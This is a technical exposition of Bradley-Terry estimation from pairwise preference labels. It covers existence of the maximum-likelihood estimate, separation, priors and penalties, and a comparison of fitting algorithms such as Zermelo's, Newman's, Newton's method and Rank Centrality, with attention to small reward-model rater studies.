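Identification requires only a connected comparison graph, but a finite estimate also depends on who won, as Bong and Rinaldo explain in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2022). The win graph has an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 proved that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that one can follow arrows from any response to any other. Equivalently, however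 one splits the responses into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose one group never lost to the other. Raising all of its scores by the same amount leaves the gaps within each group unchanged and makes every win over the other group more probable. The likelihood therefore has no finite maximum. (If the groups never met, it stays level instead, and the maximum isn't unique.)

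The condition is also sufficient. Take $n$ responses and $M$ labels, and let $R$ be the distance between the highest and lowest scores. In a strongly connected win graph, a chain of at most $n-1$ wins leads from the lowest response to the highest. At least one step in the chain must climb by $R/(n-1)$ or more, which means that a response beat another whose score was that much higher. That label alone contributes less than $-R/(n-1)$ to the log-likelihood, and no label contributes more than zero, so

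$$\ell(s) < -\frac{R}{n-1}.$$

Equal scores give $\ell = -M\log 2$. Scores whose highest and lowest values differ by more than $(n-1)M\log 2$ therefore fit worse than equal scores, so the maximum lies within a bounded range. It is unique because the log-likelihood is strictly concave once the additive constant in the scores is fixed.

For example, suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in all 10. C has no wins, so its score is minus infinity. If a rater then compares A with C once and chooses C, the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A. This one surprising label makes the fitted scores finite, at 3.11 for A, 2.25 for B and 0 for C, so the gap between B and C falls from infinity to 2.25.

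Changing the noise curve doesn't avoid the problem. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) notes that Thurstone's model also has no maximum-likelihood estimate in these cases. According to *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects* (2025), estimates that match expected wins to observed wins under other noise curves also require strong connection.

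### Separation in logistic regression

The same problem occurs in logistic regression, where statisticians call it separation. In 1984 Adelin Albert and John Anderson divided datasets into three cases. In pairwise terms, separation is complete if some set of scores puts the winner strictly above the loser in every comparison. It is quasi-complete if no set of scores does this, but some set puts the winner strictly above the loser in at least one comparison and ties them in the rest. Otherwise the data overlap, and all the estimates are finite only in this case.

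*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) connected these cases to the win graph. If paths of arrows lead both ways between two responses, the fitted probability for that pair lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they lead only from A to B, the fitted probability that A wins is 1. If they lead neither way, the data don't determine the probability. This can happen even when the comparison graph is connected. For example, if A beat both B and C, and nobody compared B with C, the fitted scores of B and C are both infinitely far below A's, and their order is undetermined.

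Software doesn't always report separation. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. The standard R routine gave the team a score of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 844.97 and no warning. The actual estimate is −∞, and its standard error is infinite. Dividing the reported score by its standard error gives −0.02, so the usual significance test finds no evidence that the 76ers were worse than the Spurs, who had won 13 of 17. A separate check detected the separation.

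If the score is a weighted sum of features, separation means that some choice of weights ranks every labelled pair correctly. A model with few weights can avoid separation even when each pair has only one label. For instance, if length is the only feature and raters choose the longer response in 60 of 100 pairs, the estimated weight on length is finite. A network flexible enough to rank every training pair correctly can still produce separation.

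### A rater who never contradicts himself

Suppose one rater compares ten responses in all 45 pairs and always follows the same order. The win graph has no cycles, so this is complete separation. Any scores in the right order, multiplied by a large enough constant, bring the likelihood as close to 1 as desired. This works whether the top three scores start as 3, 2 and 1 or as 100, 2 and 1, so the labels determine the order of the scores but not the gaps between them. Asking the same rater again won't help if he gives the same answers.

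The scale has to come from inconsistency within a rater's labels or disagreement between raters. If five raters judge A and B, and four prefer A, the estimated gap is 1.39. This gap measures how divided the raters are, even if each of them was certain.

An erratic rater can look perfectly consistent when there are few labels. Suppose three responses have score gaps of 1.39 between neighbours, and the rater labels each of the three pairs once. In 92.5% of cases the labels fit an order exactly, so no finite estimate exists. In the other 7.5% they form a cycle, and the three estimated scores are equal, so any finite estimate from these three labels has a scale of zero. A rater who flipped a coin would produce a finite estimate more often, 25% of the time.

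### How often a pair is one-sided

If two responses are compared $n$ times and the better one wins each comparison with probability $p$, the same response wins every time with probability $p^n + (1-p)^n$.

| True choice probability | True gap | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 28% | 9% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 52% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
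| 0.95 | 2.94 | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Large gaps are the most likely to have no finite estimate. In reward-model data made up of isolated pairs, no other comparisons link the two responses. If each response has its own score and all the labels favor one response, the estimated gap is therefore infinite. With 50 such pairs, ten labels on each and a true preference probability of 0.8, about five pairs have infinite estimates on average, and the chance that all 50 estimates are finite is 0.3%. Dropping the infinite estimates would bias the remaining ones because it removes the most one-sided results.

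With more than two responses, wins in both directions on every compared pair are enough for existence, provided the comparison graph is connected. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) uses this to bound the probability of failure. If every compared pair has at least $L$ labels and no response has odds above $\kappa$ to 1 against another, the estimate fails to exist with probability at most

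$$n(n-1)\left(\frac{\kappa}{1+\kappa}\right)^L.$$

For four responses and odds of at most 4 to 1, bringing this bound below 5% takes 25 labels per pair, or 150 for one prompt if raters compare every pair. The bound is cautious, because a finite estimate can exist even when one response wins every comparison with another, as long as a cycle of wins through other responses connects them. If raters compare the responses only in a chain, no such cycle is possible, so each neighboring pair needs wins in both directions.

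### Existence on large, sparse graphs

Bong and Rinaldo's theorem covers any connected comparison graph. It uses the Fisher information per comparison, in which each pair counts in proportion to its share of the comparisons times $p(1-p)$. That factor is 0.25 for an even pair and 0.05 for a pair with $p = 0.95$, because lopsided pairs rarely produce the upsets that a strongly connected win graph needs. Let $\nu$ be the second-smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. It is small when the graph has a bottleneck or when only lopsided pairs join two groups. For $n$ responses and $M$ comparisons,

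$$\nu \ge \frac{2\log n}{M} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{no finite estimate}) \le \frac{2}{\sqrt n}.$$

Suppose raters compare every pair among 100 items once, for 4,950 comparisons. If the best item beats the worst no more than about 90% of the time, the condition holds and the chance of failure is at most 20%. The true chance can be far smaller. The theorem is of little use for a handful of items, because the bound is 100% with four items and reaches 5% only with 1,600.

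On large graphs, raters need to compare only a small share of the pairs. If they compare each pair of $n$ items with the same probability, *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) notes that the graph may be disconnected when this probability is below $\log n/n$. For 1,000 items, the threshold is 0.7%, which means comparing each item with about seven others. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) credits Chen, Gao and Zhang (2022) with error bounds for the maximum-likelihood estimate at densities of the same order. So on a random graph, these bounds require only a constant factor more comparisons than connectivity does, at least when the scores stay within a fixed range. If the range grows with the number of items, Bong and Rinaldo's condition requires comparing each item with more of the others.

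Comparing items of similar quality makes upsets more common, but it can also leave the graph poorly connected. Bong and Rinaldo study a design that only compares items within a fixed number of ranks of each other. Halving that limit, with the total number of comparisons unchanged, reduces the graph's connectivity to roughly a quarter of its previous value.

These results suit data like Chatbot Arena's. They offer little reassurance about a prompt with two or four responses.

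### Six answers to a 3–0 result

All the usual ways to get a finite estimate add information to the labels. For three wins to none, they give very different gaps.

| Remedy | Estimated gap | Implied choice probability |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win added to each side | 1.95 | 0.88 |
| Firth's penalty | 1.95 | 0.88 |
| Newman's logistic prior on each score | 1.81 | 0.86 |
| One win added to each side | 1.39 | 0.80 |
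| Normal prior on the gap, standard deviation 1 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Normal prior on the gap, standard deviation 10 | 4.24 | 0.99 |

Adding half a win to each item turns a 3–0 record into 3.5–0.5, so the estimated score difference is $\log 7 = 1.95$. Adding one win to each turns it into 4–1, so the difference is $\log 4 = 1.39$.

David Firth's 1993 penalty adds half the logarithm of the determinant of the Fisher information to the log-likelihood. For one pair with $m$ labels, the information is $m\,p(1-p)$, so apart from a constant the penalty is $\tfrac12\log p + \tfrac12\log(1-p)$, which is the same as adding half a win for each side. With more than two responses, the penalty depends on the whole comparison design. Kosmidis and Firth prove that it gives finite estimates whenever the model is identified, and that it pulls the fitted probabilities towards one half.

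Finite estimates have finite standard errors, which can also mislead. After a 3–0 result, the usual 95% interval around Firth's estimate runs from −1.5 to 5.4. No other result from three labels gives a higher upper limit, so the interval never contains a true gap of 6. Kosmidis and Firth point out that this happens at any confidence level when the true value is large enough.

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, starts from a response's chance of beating an average one and assumes that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. This gives each score a logistic prior, with density

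$$\frac{1}{(1+e^{s})(1+e^{-s})} = \sigma(s)\,\sigma(-s).$$

The right-hand side is also the probability of one win and one loss against an opponent with a score of 0. The prior therefore amounts to adding two fictitious comparisons per response, which makes the win graph strongly connected whatever the raters chose.

Ridge regularisation subtracts $c$ times the sum of squared scores from the log-likelihood. Maximising this gives the most probable set of scores under independent normal priors with variance $1/(2c)$. Under a very wide normal prior, large gaps between scores are typical, so the prior is not neutral. With a standard deviation of 10, three unanimous labels are enough to push the estimated choice probability to 99%.

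### Fitting the whole distribution

The estimates in the table are single best values. Full Bayesian fitting keeps the whole posterior distribution, which better shows how uncertain the gap remains after three labels. With a standard normal prior on the gap, the posterior has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The prior had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the labels reduced the spread by only a fifth. Under the wide prior, the posterior peaks at 4.2 but has a mean of about 9, because a long range of large gaps fits the labels almost equally well.

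The direction of the preference is less sensitive to the prior. The posterior probability that A is better is 97% with the half-win prior, 94% with the one-win prior and 88% with the standard normal.

Bayesian fitting doesn't help if the prior is flat over all scores. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, notes that the posterior then has a finite total probability only under Ford's condition, which a finite maximum-likelihood estimate also requires.

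### Added wins between responses that nobody compared

With several responses, it also matters which pairs receive the added wins. In an example from Yan, A beats B in two of three comparisons, C beats D in two of three, and A beats C in the only comparison between the two groups. Conner and Grant proposed in 2000 adding the same number of wins $\varepsilon$ to both sides of every possible pair. In Yan's example, this method ranks the responses A, B, C, D when $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but A, C, B, D when $\varepsilon = 0.5$.

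Yan adds wins only to the pairs that raters compared. In the example, the order is A, B, C, D for every value of $\varepsilon$ tried, but the gap between A and C is $\log\frac{1+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which falls from 6.9 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$ to 0.7 when $\varepsilon = 1$. Raters disagreed about A and B, so $\varepsilon$ has much less influence on the gap between them, which falls only from 0.69 to 0.41 over the same range.

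Yan's version gives a unique solution only if the comparison graph is connected, so a failure of identification is still visible. Newman's prior and ridge give a unique solution even when the graph is disconnected, because they pull every score toward 0, and the failure can then go unnoticed. In a dataset with one pair per prompt, they would centre each prompt's two scores on 0, so scores from different prompts would look comparable when they aren't.

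### Reporting only the order

Another option is to report no number where the labels don't determine one. Butler and Whelan's procedure finds the groups of responses that arrows connect in both directions and fits finite scores within each group. Between groups, it reports only which one is ahead, or that the labels give no order. If A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons and B beats C in all 10, the procedure puts A 1.39 above B and C below both, with no estimate of how far below.

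Reporting only the order avoids inventing a scale, but the order can also rest on little evidence. One label is enough to place a new response below all the others. If raters choose the better response with probability 0.6, that label is wrong 40% of the time. Each such placement should therefore be reported with the number of labels behind it.

When one item wins every comparison, the results still give a lower confidence limit for the reward gap, but no upper limit. From 3–0 alone, the one-sided 95% lower limit for the choice probability is $0.05^{1/3} = 0.37$, which corresponds to a gap of −0.54. From 10–0 alone, it is 0.74, which corresponds to a gap of 1.05.

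### Choosing a prior

Whelan proposes four requirements for a prior that favours no item in advance:

- Swapping two items should not change it.
- Swapping winning and losing should not change it.
- Its total probability should be finite.
- Removing an item should leave the prior for the others as it was.

Independent normal priors with a common mean and variance meet all four requirements. So do priors equivalent to equal numbers of wins and losses against a fictitious opponent, which include Newman's. The Jeffreys prior, which is behind Firth's penalty, fails the last requirement. Before any games, it gives the teams in a two-team league a 25% chance of splitting a pair of games. Adding a third team lowers that chance to about 22%, even if the third team hasn't played. For a reward model, sampling a third response would change what the prior implies about the first two.

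The requirements leave the width of the prior open. For the 2017 baseball season, *Hierarchical Bayesian Bradley-Terry for Applications in Major League Baseball* (Phelan and Whelan, 2017) treats the width as uncertain and centres it on 0.26, the estimated standard deviation of team scores in 2016, so the prior isn't set using the 2017 games themselves. That estimate was between 0.24 and 0.32 in every season from 2010 to 2016. Each team plays 162 games, and a prior of this kind moved the top team's 2017 score only from 0.52 to 0.47. It would matter far more with three games, where a 3–0 result between two teams would give an estimated gap of just 0.19. Such a narrow prior is sensible for baseball, where teams are close, but it would be a strange assumption about chatbot answers.

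An easy way to judge a prior is to work out what it implies about choices before seeing any labels. The table shows these implications for priors on a single gap. Repeat agreement is the chance that two independent choices on the same pair match.

| Prior on the gap | Share of pairs more one-sided than 88–12 | Expected repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 5% | 59% |
| One win each side | 24% | 67% |
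| Half a win each side | 45% | 75% |

The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with their earlier choices in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. This is closest to the rate implied by the one-win prior, but the margin of error includes the rates implied by all three priors. Telling the first two priors apart by two standard errors would take about 150 repeats. For a team with few raters, repeating some comparisons may be a better use of labels than covering a few more pairs once, because the repeats give some evidence about the scale, which would otherwise come only from the prior.

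Readers can judge the resulting scores only if the report states the prior and its width, gives the main results under at least one other reasonable width, and marks the gaps that would be infinite without the prior. If adding half a win to each side produces a marked gap of 1.95, the report should also state that adding one win to each side would have produced a gap of 1.39.

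## Zermelo's algorithm and other ways to compute the estimate

Zermelo's algorithm computes the Bradley–Terry maximum-likelihood estimate. If it runs to convergence, it gives the same score gaps as logistic regression on the same labels, so it identifies nothing that logistic regression doesn't, and the gaps are still in units of the raters' noise. The choice of algorithm does affect how long the computation takes and how wrong the scores are if it stops too soon.

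The two methods agree because of the win-count condition. When a finite estimate exists, only one set of score gaps makes every response's expected wins equal its actual wins, so any procedure that converges to gaps with this property converges to the estimate.

### Zermelo's update

Let $W_i$ be the total wins of response $i$, and let $m_{ij} = w_{ij} + w_{ji}$ be the number of times raters compared $i$ with $j$. In terms of strengths, the model expects $i$ to win $\sum_{j \ne i} m_{ij}\,\pi_i/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$ comparisons. Setting this equal to $W_i$, as the win-count condition requires, and dividing by $\pi_i$ gives

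$$\frac{W_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{m_{ij}}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

This equation has no general closed-form solution, because $\pi_i$ appears on both sides. Zermelo solved for the $\pi_i$ on the left and used the current strengths on the right:

$$\pi_i' = \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j \ne i} m_{ij}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)} = \pi_i \times \frac{\text{actual wins of } i}{\text{expected wins of } i}.$$

If a response has won 6 comparisons when the current strengths predict 4, the algorithm multiplies its strength by 1.5. Each pass updates every response once, and the passes continue until the strengths stop changing. Programs often rescale the strengths after each pass so that their product is 1, which doesn't change the gaps between reward scores.

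Minorisation–maximisation explains why the update works. The method replaces a function that is hard to maximise with a simpler one that lies below it everywhere and touches it at the current point. Each win of $i$ over $j$ adds $\log \pi_i - \log(\pi_i + \pi_j)$ to the log-likelihood, and the difficult part is the second term, which ties two strengths together. A convex curve lies above its tangent lines, so for any positive $x$ and $y$,

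$$-\log x \ge -\log y - \frac{x}{y} + 1.$$

Take $x$ to be the new sum $\pi_i' + \pi_j'$ and $y$ the current sum. Apart from a constant, the lower bound on the log-likelihood is then

$$\sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}\left[\log \pi_i' - \frac{\pi_i' + \pi_j'}{\pi_i + \pi_j}\right].$$

Each new strength now appears in separate terms, and maximising them gives Zermelo's update. Since the bound equals the log-likelihood at the current strengths, raising the bound also raises the log-likelihood. Newman credits Hunter (2004) with showing that the two algorithms are identical for the Bradley–Terry model, so deriving the update this way doesn't make the computation faster, but it helps explain why it is slow. The bound curves more sharply than the log-likelihood, so its maximum is usually closer to the current point than the log-likelihood's maximum is.

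### Newman's rearrangement

Newman starts from the same equation but groups the terms differently. Subtracting the part of the right-hand side that comes from wins leaves

$$\frac{1}{\pi_i}\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{w_{ij}\,\pi_j}{\pi_i + \pi_j} = \sum_{j \ne i} \frac{w_{ji}}{\pi_i + \pi_j},$$

and solving for the first $\pi_i$ gives the update

$$\pi_i' = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,\pi_j/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}{\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ji}/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}.$$

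Both updates belong to a family indexed by a number $\alpha \ge 0$:

$$\pi_i' = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}(\alpha\pi_i + \pi_j)/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}{\sum_{j \ne i} (\alpha w_{ij} + w_{ji})/(\pi_i + \pi_j)}.$$

Zermelo's algorithm is the case $\alpha = 1$ and Newman's iteration is $\alpha = 0$. To see what $\alpha$ does, write $V_i = \sum_j w_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$ for the weighted wins, $L_i = \sum_j w_{ji}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$ for the weighted losses, and $\pi_i^{N}$ for the value that Newman's iteration would give. The formula then becomes a weighted average of that value and the current one:

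$$\pi_i' = \frac{L_i\,\pi_i^{N} + \alpha V_i\,\pi_i}{L_i + \alpha V_i}.$$

Zermelo's update therefore moves each score only part of the way to the value Newman's update would give. The step is shortest for responses that win most of their comparisons, because their $V_i$ is large compared with $L_i$.

Newman's value $\pi_i^{N}$ equals the true strength $\pi_i^*$, whatever the current $\pi_i$ is, if the win counts match the model exactly and all the other strengths are already correct. Substituting $w_{ij} = m_{ij}\pi_i^*/(\pi_i^*+\pi_j^*)$, where the stars mark true strengths, shows this. Under the same conditions, Zermelo's update gives an average of $\pi_i^*$ and the current $\pi_i$. Real win counts don't match the model exactly, and the other strengths also start out wrong, so Newman's iteration still needs several passes.

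Newman proves that, for every $\alpha \ge 0$, updating the responses' strengths one after another converges to the maximum-likelihood estimate from any positive starting strengths, provided a finite estimate exists. When a response has won every comparison, the denominator in his iteration is zero and the response's strength immediately becomes infinite, making the problem obvious. Under Zermelo's algorithm, that strength grows without limit but by a shrinking proportion at each update, so a program can stop and print a score that looks ordinary.

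### Stopping after one pass

Suppose raters compare A with B, B with C and A with C four times each, and choose the first-named response three times in each pair. A has 6 wins, B has 4 and C has 2. The algorithm starts with all strengths at 1 and updates A, B and C in that order, using the latest values.

Under Zermelo's algorithm, A is expected to win 4 of its 8 comparisons and has won 6, so its strength becomes 1.5. The next two updates use that value:

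$$\pi_B = \frac{4}{4/2.5 + 4/2} = 1.11, \qquad \pi_C = \frac{2}{4/2.5 + 4/2.11} = 0.57.$$

Newman's iteration gives

$$\pi_A = \frac{3/2 + 3/2}{1/2 + 1/2} = 3, \qquad \pi_B = \frac{3/4 + 3/2}{3/4 + 1/2} = 1.8, \qquad \pi_C = \frac{3/4 + 1.8/2.8}{3/4 + 3/2.8} = 0.76.$$

The table converts these strengths and later ones to score gaps.

| Method and number of passes | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | Gap A–C | Fitted probability of A over C |
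|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zermelo, 1 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Zermelo, 2 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.78 |
| Zermelo, 5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.48 | 0.82 |
| Newman, 1 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 1.37 | 0.80 |
| Newman, 2 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.53 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-likelihood estimate | 0.76 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 0.82 |

After one pass, Zermelo's algorithm has covered only 64% of the gap between A and C. Anyone who stopped there would conclude that the responses are closer together, or the raters noisier, than the labels indicate. The estimated gap between B and C is also more than twice the one between A and B, when the two should be equal. The order is already correct, so a test that checks only the ranking wouldn't reveal these errors.

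The gaps come out too small because the scores started equal. Starting values that are too far apart make them too large. If A starts 6 above C, with B halfway between them, A is still 3.46 above C after one pass of Zermelo's algorithm.

The log-likelihood is a poor guide to when to stop, because it is nearly flat around its maximum. In the example, the first pass of Zermelo's algorithm achieves 86% of the possible rise in log-likelihood. Two passes achieve 97%, but the gap between A and C is then still 15% too small. Newman prefers a criterion based on win probabilities for a similar reason.

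The scores can still be far from the estimate even when they change little from one pass to the next. If each pass multiplies the remaining error by a factor $\rho$, the error left after the last pass is about $\rho/(1-\rho)$ times the last change. This error is about the same size as the last change when $\rho = 0.5$, but about 99 times as large when $\rho = 0.99$, so a last change of 0.01 would then mean an error of about 1.

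### Iteration counts on real data

Newman compared the two algorithms on simulated and real data, updating the strengths one at a time from random starting values. He counted the passes until every item's probability of beating an average item was within one millionth of its final value, and averaged the counts over 100 runs.

| Data | Items | Comparisons | Zermelo's passes | Newman's passes | Speed-up |
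|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1,270 | 12 | 104 |
| Dominance among captive wolves | 15 | 10,382 | 2,410 | 145 | 17 |
| Dominance among vervet monkeys | 63 | 11,621 | 232 | 19 | 12 |
| American football plays | 32 | 35,741 | 49 | 15 | 3.4 |
| Survey about politicians | 67 | 76,632 | 54 | 8 | 7.1 |
| Ages of people in photographs | 9,097 | 247,531 | 911 | 22 | 41 |

In a Python program on an ordinary computer, Zermelo's algorithm took about a minute on the wolf data, and Newman's took 3 seconds. On the photographs, Zermelo's took more than 8 minutes and Newman's took 11 seconds. The well-known speedup of about a hundred times comes from simulated data, and the speedup was smaller on the real datasets.

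The algorithms don't always converge faster with fewer items. Both needed more passes for the 15 wolves than for the 9,097 photographs. Zermelo's algorithm took 2,410 passes to reach such precision, which implies that it removed only about 0.5% of the remaining error per pass near the end. The error could then be nearly 200 times the last change, so a program that stopped when scores changed by less than 0.001 could leave them wrong by almost 0.2.

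Newman's logistic prior, which adds one win and one loss against an average opponent for each item, slowed convergence in some cases. For the football data, the number of passes rose to 19,200 for Zermelo's algorithm and 6,000 for Newman's. This is probably because the labels determine the gaps between teams but not their common level, which now depends on two fictitious comparisons per team, compared with more than a thousand real ones. If so, the gaps would have settled much earlier. This should be less of a problem with only a few labels per response, because the prior then has more relative weight.

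Newman also covers labels that can be ties, such as "about the same" on a labelling screen. He uses a model that Roger Davidson proposed in 1970, in which ties become rarer as the score gap $\Delta$ between two items grows:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + \tfrac12\left(e^{\Delta/2} + e^{-\Delta/2}\right)}.$$

Here $\nu$ is the odds of a tie between equally strong items. His iteration was about 4 to 11 times faster than Davidson's on three real datasets. The treatment of ties, unlike the choice of solver, can change the scale. If raters prefer A six times, prefer B twice and call four comparisons ties, Davidson's model fitted to that pair gives a gap of $\log 3 = 1.10$. Counting each tie as half a win for each item gives 8 wins to 4 and a gap of $\log 2 = 0.69$.

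### Updating together or in turn

The speed of Newman's iteration depends on updating the strengths one at a time, with each update using the new values already computed for other responses. Updating them all at once from the old values can prevent the iteration from converging.

Two responses are enough to show this. Suppose A beats B in 3 of 4 comparisons, so the correct ratio of strengths is 3. Newman's update reduces to $\pi_A' = 3\pi_B$ and $\pi_B' = \pi_A/3$. Starting from 1 and 1, updating both together gives 3 and 1/3, then 1 and 1 again, so the ratio alternates between 9 and 1 forever. Updating A first and then B gives 3 and 1, which is correct after one pass. (Zermelo's algorithm also gets this pair right in one pass, but only if it updates both strengths together.)

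Ruijian Han, Ding Lu and Yiming Xu explain this behaviour in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (July 2026), which studies how quickly the error shrinks near the solution. They show that updating the strengths simultaneously with $\alpha$ below 1 can fail to converge, while updating them in turn always converges locally. The failures include cases where the comparison graph is bipartite, meaning that the items form two groups and raters compare items only across groups. A chain of comparisons from A to B to C is bipartite, with B in one group and A and C in the other, and so is any isolated pair.

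They also simulated 500 items with 100 comparisons for each compared pair and reported the factor by which each pass shrinks the error. The table converts those factors into the number of passes needed to make the error ten times smaller.

| Comparison graph | Zermelo, together | Zermelo, in turn | Newman, together | Newman, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly connected | 14 | 14 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
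| Two clusters | 30 | 24 | 13 | 6.6 |
| Nearly bipartite | 13 | 13 | 12 | 1.1 |

Updating the scores one at a time makes little difference to Zermelo's algorithm on most graphs, but on a nearly bipartite graph it accounts for almost all of the advantage of Newman's algorithm over Zermelo's. Every method is slower on a graph with two clusters, where relatively few comparisons determine the clusters' relative scores.

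Newman found that $\alpha = 0$ converged fastest in his experiments, but he could prove only that some values below 1 beat Zermelo's algorithm. He analyzed how each strength responds to its own previous value but left out the effect of errors in the other strengths. Han and colleagues included those effects and proved that $\alpha = 0$ gives the fastest convergence when strengths are updated in turn, provided that the graph is bipartite, the algorithm updates one whole group before the other, and the win counts equal their expected values under the model.

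In a simulated bipartite example, Newman's iteration was about 17 times faster than Zermelo's when it updated one group at a time and about 7 times faster when it updated in a random order. With the random order, convergence no longer became steadily faster as $\alpha$ fell to 0. The proof therefore doesn't establish which value is best for an arbitrary set of labels, though there are strong practical reasons to use $\alpha = 0$. On records of monkeys, tennis players and students answering maths problems, the measured convergence factors were close to the fitted Bradley–Terry model's predictions.

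### Newton's method and gradient ascent

Newton's method updates the scores using both the slope and the curvature of the log-likelihood. The slope $g_i$ is response $i$'s actual wins minus its expected wins. The curvature comes from the Fisher information matrix $H$, whose off-diagonal entry for responses $i$ and $j$ is $-m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$ and whose diagonal makes each row sum to zero. Each step solves $Hd = g$, with the entries of $d$ summing to zero, and adds $d$ to the scores.

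In the three-response example, the slopes are 2, 0 and −2 when the scores are equal, and the first step puts A's score 1.33 above C's. The second step widens the gap to 1.506 and the third to 1.5126, which is within about 0.00001 of the solution. Standard logistic-regression software usually uses this method.

Newton's method can fail from a bad starting point. For the pair in which A won 3 of 4 comparisons, if A's score starts 6 above B's, the log-likelihood has so little curvature that the first step reduces the gap by about 100. Starting from equal scores usually avoids this, and shortening any step that lowers the likelihood adds a further safeguard.

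According to Newman, Newton's method is typically the fastest for a few items, but the computation in each step grows with the cube of the number of items. For the photographs, $9{,}097^3$ is about 750 billion, roughly three million times the number of comparisons. The computation in each pass of Newman's iteration grows only with the number of comparisons. Methods that exploit the many zeros in $H$ can reduce Newton's disadvantage, but a study with 20 responses doesn't need them.

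Gradient ascent uses only the slope, adding $\eta g_i$ to each score, where $\eta$ is a step size that the user chooses. In the example, a step size of 1/3 gives successive gaps between A and C of 1.33, 1.46 and 1.50. With a step size of 1/30, the gap is only 0.88 after ten steps. A stopping rule based on small changes could end the second run far too early, because small steps produce small changes even far from the solution.

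Fang and colleagues report a 2023 result by Vojnović and co-workers that gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood, with a suitable step size, converges at the same rate as Zermelo's algorithm up to constant factors, though these can matter in practice. Gradient methods also work when a network computes the scores, while Zermelo's update doesn't because it needs a separate strength for each response.

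An Elo update is a gradient step based on a single comparison, as Fang and colleagues note. The example's twelve labels can be arranged in four rounds of A–B, B–C and A–C. One pass through them with Elo's common step size of 32 points gives a gap between A and C of 0.70 if the three upsets come in the first round and 0.46 if they come in the last. The estimated gap from the same labels is 1.51 in any order. Elo suits players whose strength changes over time, but a single pass through a small, fixed set of labels understates the gaps and makes them depend on the order.

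### Rank Centrality

Spectral methods compute a different estimate. The best known, Rank Centrality, uses a random walk between responses that tends to go from losers to winners. From response $i$, the walk moves to $j$ with probability proportional to the share of comparisons between $i$ and $j$ that $j$ won. Each response's estimated strength is the long-run share of time that the walk spends there.

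With exact Bradley–Terry probabilities, this gives the true strengths up to a common factor. If the walker is at each response in proportion to its strength, the traffic from $i$ to $j$ is proportional to

$$\pi_i \times \frac{\pi_j}{\pi_i + \pi_j},$$

which equals the traffic from $j$ to $i$, so the proportions don't change. Chen and colleagues describe the calculation as finding the leading left eigenvector of the matrix of transition probabilities, much as in Google's PageRank.

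Observed shares rarely fit the model exactly, and when they don't, Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood disagree. In the three-response example, the walker spends 60% of the time at A, 25.7% at B and 14.3% at C. This puts A 0.85 above B and B 0.59 above C, while maximum likelihood estimates both gaps at 0.76. Reversing every label would change only the sign of each maximum-likelihood gap. Under Rank Centrality, A would go from 0.85 above B to 0.59 below it. That is awkward for rater studies, where the size of a gap shouldn't depend on whether raters are asked to pick the better response or the worse one.

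The difference arises because, near the true strengths, Rank Centrality gives each pair of responses $\pi_i + \pi_j$ times the weight that maximum likelihood gives it, apart from a common factor. It therefore relies too heavily on comparisons that involve strong responses. Dividing each transition by the current estimate of $\pi_i + \pi_j$ corrects this. In the example, one such correction makes both gaps 0.76. Fang and colleagues explain that the I-LSR algorithm, whose first round is Rank Centrality, repeats this correction to reach the maximum-likelihood estimate.

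How much accuracy Rank Centrality loses relative to maximum likelihood depends on how unequal the responses are. Suppose the true score gaps from A to B and from B to C are both 1.39, and raters compare all three pairs equally often. A large-sample calculation shows how many more labels Rank Centrality needs to be as precise as maximum likelihood.

| Gap | Extra labels needed |
|---|---|
| A–B | 4% |
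| A–C | 14% |
| B–C | 45% |

The loss is largest for the two weaker responses, and it disappears when all three have equal strength. Fang and colleagues survey results guaranteeing that, on large random graphs, Rank Centrality gives accurate scores at about the same sparsity as maximum likelihood. They also describe a two-step spectral method with estimated weights that matches the large-sample efficiency of maximum likelihood under suitable conditions. These results make spectral methods attractive for quick estimates on large datasets, but we can conclude little from them about a dozen labels. Rank Centrality can also fail to give finite scores, because it assigns a strength of zero to a response with no wins.

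### Choosing a method for a small rater study

For a study with up to a few hundred responses, logistic regression fitted by Newton's method is a sensible default. It runs in a fraction of a second and produces the information matrix needed for the standard errors of gaps between scores. It can also include other terms, such as one for raters' tendency to choose the response on the left. Someone writing a program from scratch may prefer Newman's iteration, which takes only a few lines of code, but should update the strengths one at a time.

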